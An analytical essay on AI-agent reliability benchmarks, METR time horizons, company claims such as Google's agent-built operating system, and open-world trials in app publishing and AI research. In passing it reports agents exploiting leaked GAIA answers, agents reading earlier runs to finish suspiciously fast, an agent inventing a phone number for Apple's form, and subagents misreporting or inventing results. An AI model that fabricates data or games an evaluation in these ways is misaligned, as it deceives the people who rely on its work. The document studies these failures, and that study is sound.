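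The February version covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 released over 24 months, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also did the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so any variation came from sources such as server load and rounding in the hardware. This may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

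For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. The testing software injected faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of tool calls, and separately changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Better ways to estimate confidence exist, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that they are impractical for most customers. GPT-4o also read the logs to judge whether agents had broken rules, and how seriously, so its errors could affect the safety scores.

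The team used one scaffold per benchmark and has not yet tested Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This gap is important because the choice of scaffold greatly changed scores on the group's CORE-Bench.

### Results by dimension

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models, and on the dashboard it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if, for example, all five of its runs agreed on 77% of tasks and split four to one on the rest. Agents repeated the same mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) more consistently than the same order (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

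Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults, but the test may have been easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before returning an error to the agent. The agent would therefore receive an error for only 10.5% of injected faults, or about 2% of all calls.

Rewording lowered accuracy more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The top-ranked agent scored 0.84, so it lost about a sixth of its accuracy when the wording changed. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent on a completely different web search. Some rewordings may also have dropped a necessary detail, because the filtering the team describes removed only formatting debris and very short texts.

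Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Part of the apparent overconfidence on the full τ-bench came from wrong answer keys, which marked correct work as failed and so made justified confidence look excessive. But agents remained poor at telling their successes from their failures. Discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and the most accurate agent was at the bottom of that range. It was right 80% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where higher is better. It could have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

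Newer models broke fewer rules. Compliance ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, and the most common violations in τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

### Newer models and leaked answers

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026. The team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the dashboard has no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

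The team also found and closed three leaks in its GAIA scaffold:

- Agents could open a folder containing each task's full input file, which included the correct answer.
- The file paths of attachments contained GAIA's name, so an agent could work out which benchmark it was taking.
- Agents often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers.

The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had held agents back, including a missing software package that made them fail every task with an Excel file. A leak can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up an answer can get it right every time.

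### The corrected consistency formula

Four readers independently told the team that its original formula for outcome consistency was wrong. The formula divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. The team had calculated the variance with a method meant for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which multiplied it by 5/4 when there were five runs. Four successes in five runs therefore gave 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software clipped to 0. The corrected formula gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for the same results.

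| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The original metric was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. In February the team reported scores of 30% to 75%, which are not comparable with the current ones.

More fundamentally, outcome consistency still depends on accuracy after the correction, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. When an agent improves from zero successes in five runs to four in five, its outcome consistency drops from 1 to 0.36. An agent that starts to solve hard tasks some of the time will therefore look less consistent than one that always fails them. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten more accurate agents.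 Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that low accuracy can produce consistent failure. The chance that all k runs succeed, pass^k, avoids this problem because it never falls when an agent's success rate rises.

### Whether the gain is small

The study's main finding is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Comparing the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the dashboard makes that finding look doubtful.

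| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The 0.18 gain in reliability, though it looks small, cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. The shortfall in accuracy fell by 70%, so by this measure reliability did not lag very far behind accuracy.

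However, predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the overall score, and the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always reports complete confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise without the agent getting any better at judging its own work. The Brier score therefore doesn't meet the standard Rabanser and colleagues set in their February post, where they wrote that they had designed the metrics so that "accuracy gains don't automatically lead to reliability gains".

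A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asked whether some of the metrics overlap and objected that equal weights don't suit every use, because a financial firm would care much more about severe errors than about uneven computing costs. The dashboard figures show a large overlap between reliability and accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

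The gains in consistency and robustness can therefore fairly be called "small", but that description is questionable for the overall score. Even for those two, the evidence is imperfect, because the consistency formula penalizes partial progress and most robustness scores were already near the maximum. The best support for the headline is the GAIA result for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which compares new models with their direct predecessors.

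### Objections and the demand for "nines"

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, but say they settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it. They also accept that more reliability isn't always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use, so they suggest that users drop or reweight metrics to fit the task.

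They demand 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in autonomous, high-stakes work, which allows between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The stricter limit resembles the top level of an industrial safety standard, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. But accuracy also counts harmless failures, which the standard excludes.

Testing for such levels of reliability would also take far more runs than current benchmarks provide. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. For less than one failure in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The cleaned part of τ-bench gives 130 runs per agent.

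The team expects each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If going from 90% to 99% reliability took two years, for example, reaching 99.999% would take another six. The team therefore rejects a straight-line projection of its reliability scores, which would have agents reaching 100% in three years.

### METR's more optimistic measurements

METR's data suggest faster progress. METR gives agents software tasks that human experts have also done, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to how long the task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

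METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. This would mean that reliability follows capability after a delay. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach GPT-5's 50% horizon in about ten months.

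METR's curve also fits the team's expectation that each "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, is equally hard to gain, but it implies fairly quick progress. If GPT-5's curve held at very high success rates, each nine would take about 16 months for tasks of a given length. An agent could go from 90% to 99.9% success in a little under three years.

That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR has measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, where a small improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. The overall trend is more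 robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% when the analysis allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

Measurements have become less precise as agents have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reported that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended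 tasks.

Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam discusses the criticism that some real requests are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length.

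METR's results are good evidence that agents are quickly becoming more dependable on well-specified software tasks. But a time horizon measures accuracy at a given task length, so it can't show whether an agent can detect its own errors, how much damage its failures do, or whether those failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest.

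### Unreliability as a security problem

The reliability study excludes deliberate attacks. It rewords prompts the way ordinary users might, but an attacker can search for a wording that makes an agent misbehave, so an agent with a high robustness score could still be easy to hijack.

The team nevertheless told the US government that an unreliable agent is a security risk even if nobody attacks it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had asked for advice on agent security. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases, which means it enforces the airline's policy inconsistently without any outside interference. The team also warned that when agents use each other's output,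 the others can accept one agent's error as fact.

It recommended that organizations set minimum reliability scores before using agents outside a test environment, retest them regularly and provide ways to undo their actions. It asked the government to standardize reliability tests, check the quality of benchmarks and write guidance for uses such as healthcare and finance. It also proposed a system for reporting agent failures, modeled on the one that pilots and other aviation staff use.

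In the team's own tests, newer models broke fewer rules and reported their confidence more accurately, so the submission's conclusion that reliability failures "have not diminished with capability progress" is too sweeping. The evidence is stronger for the submission's narrower warning that an organization can't assume a more accurate model will also be more consistent.

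## Checking company claims and testing agents on real tasks

### Google's operating system

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built a working operating system, a far longer task than any in the group's reliability tests. Google (2026) reported that 93 subagents, with roles such as coding and reviewing, made 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and used over 2.6 billion tokens, which would cost $916.92 at Google's prices for developers. The operating system could run the video game *Doom*, and Google wrote that the agents had built the system "from a single prompt".

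Google admitted that the system lacked decimal arithmetic, hardware acceleration and other standard features, and that the code was not as good as an experienced developer's. The first complete build had also gone suspiciously fast, because the agents were reading conversations from earlier runs that the team had forgotten to clear. The team added safeguards against cheating and started again.

Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, replied three days later with four main objections:

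- Google disclosed halfway through its post that the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines", so the result might owe more to the people who wrote it than to the model.
- Google wrote that nobody guided or corrected the agents in the final run, but did not define this. It did not say whether anyone restarted, approved or fixed anything, or how many attempts the team made.
- Computer science students often build simple operating systems, so there are plenty of examples online. Google raised the possibility of copying but reported no comparison with existing code.
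- Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check any of this.

The first objection may rest on a misreading of Google's post. The thousands of lines seem to be the instructions for coordinating the agents, not the user's request. But "single prompt" is misleading either way, because people wrote those instructions too. Rabanser and colleagues also asked whether the team had tuned its scaffold to this one task. Google offered the same scaffold to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders could try it on other software, but they couldn't check the original run.

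Rabanser and colleagues credited Google with reporting the cost, which many companies had not done for similar projects. The $916.92 covers only the successful run, not earlier attempts or staff time. Rabanser and colleagues also accepted Google's account as evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected in the comments that an account nobody could check was no evidence of this. The reader had a point, since Google's software automatically replaced subagents that stopped making progress, so individual agents could get stuck while the team kept going.

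### Other launches

Two projects from early 2026 had already divided opinion. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents for a week to write a web browser with over a million lines of code. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It could compile Linux, a widely used operating system.

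In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) wrote that the compiler and browser projects were strong evidence that agents could work productively for a long time on well-specified tasks, but weaker evidence that agents could produce software good enough for real use. In the essay version, they cited user complaints that the compiler failed on "hello world", a beginner's first program, and that the browser froze on its welcome page. They thought people disagreed so sharply partly because it was unclear which of the two abilities each project was testing.

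In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on GPT-5.6 doesn't mention this contribution. The omission is a good reason to ask for details, but it doesn't show that the claim was false.

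### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of project an open-world evaluation. An agent works on one or a few long, messy tasks. People may help it past incidental obstacles, and evaluators study its logs closely instead of relying on an automatic score. Kapoor and colleagues recommend six practices, and Google's post fully meets only one.

| Recommended practice | Google's operating system |
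|---|---|
| State which ability the test measures and what success would show | Partly: Google listed missing features but drew broad conclusions |
| Record when and why people step in | No |
| Analyze the logs and publish them | No |
| Monitor the agent live for unintended actions | Partly: one subagent looked for faked tests |
| Do trial runs first | Partly: Google described one earlier run but not how many there were |
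| Report the cost | Yes, for the final run |

Kapoor and colleagues defend relying on single runs because they want to find out what agents can do at best, not measure average performance, which would require large samples. One well-documented success is enough to show that something is possible, and can give institutions warning before the ability becomes cheap and common. Repeating a $20,000 project hundreds of times would also be impractical. Developers can train on any task specified precisely enough for automatic grading, so a high benchmark score may not carry over to messier work.

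This defense works better for successes than for failures, because an agent that failed once might have succeeded with a better scaffold or another attempt. Even a success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again, so open-world evaluations can't replace the group's reliability tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations can't reliably rank agents either, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

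### Publishing an iPhone app

The group runs its own open-world evaluations under the name CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), with collaborators from universities, government, non-profits and industry. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff.

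They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the right one, and nobody noticed until later. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent that the team would count unnecessary requests for help.

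The process cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Without prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.

The group warned Apple four weeks before publishing the results, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. A spammer can tolerate frequent failures, but a company publishing an app under its own name would care about the invented phone number. The trial also didn't test whether the agent could handle the difficult task of answering serious objections from Apple's reviewers, because they raised none.

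### Answering the questions of unpublished papers

The second CRUX trial tested whether agents could do AI research. Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions whose answers were not online and judges who knew the subject well. So they took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' authors grade the agents' work. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

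For each of two research questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw aimed to write a paper worthy of a top AI conference. The first question was whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for computing hardware and full web access for each question.

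The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing at the end. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed expected at least one agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

On a six-point scale, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the data paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, objected that the agent had tried a few warning signals without success and concluded that no signal inside the model could work, which he called "proof by example". He agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, so the agent's individual results were more credible than its conclusion.

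Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

- **Poor judgment of what counts as good research.** The agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Their own AI reviewers mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject", which was too generous.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviews found basic flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
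- **Little backtracking.** The agent working on the data question dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

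The agents were more honest than many collaborators expected. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the team found no significant cheating. In five cases a subagent misreported or invented a result, but the main agent caught the error each time.

### How much the failures show

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution, though it did find a real-world dataset. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left and little money for writing the paper.

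The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. The team's fix for the OpenClaw bug automatically reset an agent's session each time the bug crashed it. There were 14 resets on the data question and five on the personality question, and each erased some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor. The agent with more resets got the lower score, but two runs are too few to tell whether the resets were responsible.

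Two questions are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Before the trial, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each question, both papers would still fail 49% of the time. The detailed reviews and logs are better evidence than the scores because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance.

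The graders were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. Also, no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on their own work. The trial therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that a person with the same deadline would have done better.

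### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

The strongest contrary evidence came in October 2026 from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results, or their "experimental research taste." In each of eight tasks, the model being tested chose which experiments to run, and a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. The tasks included selecting training data and making models resistant to malicious prompts.

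Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The model could see its score on one set of data as it worked, but the final result came from a hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the tasks with the same coding agent and computing budget, and used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. They measured efficiency as:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

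If a model takes 20 hours to match an expert's final score after 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

The multiplier can exaggerate a lead because it counts the full 40 hours for the weaker side, even if that side reached its final score much earlier. Progress also looks slower when measured by the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. But the comparison is demanding, because it sets a model's average over several runs against the best expert attempt.

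### Whether the two results conflict

| | Shadow evaluation | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answer a broad question in a publishable paper | Get the best score on a defined problem |
| Feedback | AI reviews of uncertain accuracy | A reliable score, usually within ten minutes |
| Judge | Authors of the original papers | Score on hidden data |
| Human standard | A top conference paper | Best expert attempt with the same computing budget |
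| Newest models | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Size | Two questions, one main run on each and one repeat | Eight tasks, usually six runs per model on each |

The results are compatible because the agents had different jobs. An agent in TasteVal could tell from its score whether an idea worked, while an agent in the shadow evaluation had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor later called this difference between easily checked and open-ended work a "growing chasm".

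Some of the gap may be due to newer models. Opus 4.8, which failed in the shadow evaluation, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the expert baseline. Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as efficient, so it might not fail the shadow evaluation in the same way.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of their tasks messier by withholding the score and the method of calculating it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. The multiplier for an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. If missing feedback always halves efficiency and the three-month doubling continues, newer models would make up the loss in about three months. But even the messy tasks had a definite right answer, defined by a hidden score, so they don't show what happens when an agent has to choose its own goal.

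Some of the weaknesses in the shadow evaluation also appeared in TasteVal. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through. Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new method in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either, so this is little evidence about whether models are less inventive than people.

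The main disagreement is about what fast progress on checkable tasks will lead to. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expected quick progress on such tasks but did not think it would make AI progress explosive. They argued that the slowest parts of research would limit its overall speed. If agents did half the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, a project would still take just over half its original time.

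Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI might speed up its own development. The model's estimate of the chance that better research taste alone would lead to ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that abilities they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as those they did.

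The shadow evaluation suggests that some of those unmeasured abilities were weak in mid-2026, but one round can't show how quickly they are improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Also testing Opus 5.5 would show whether the model that beat the experts on TasteVal can also tell when a research question needs a different approach.
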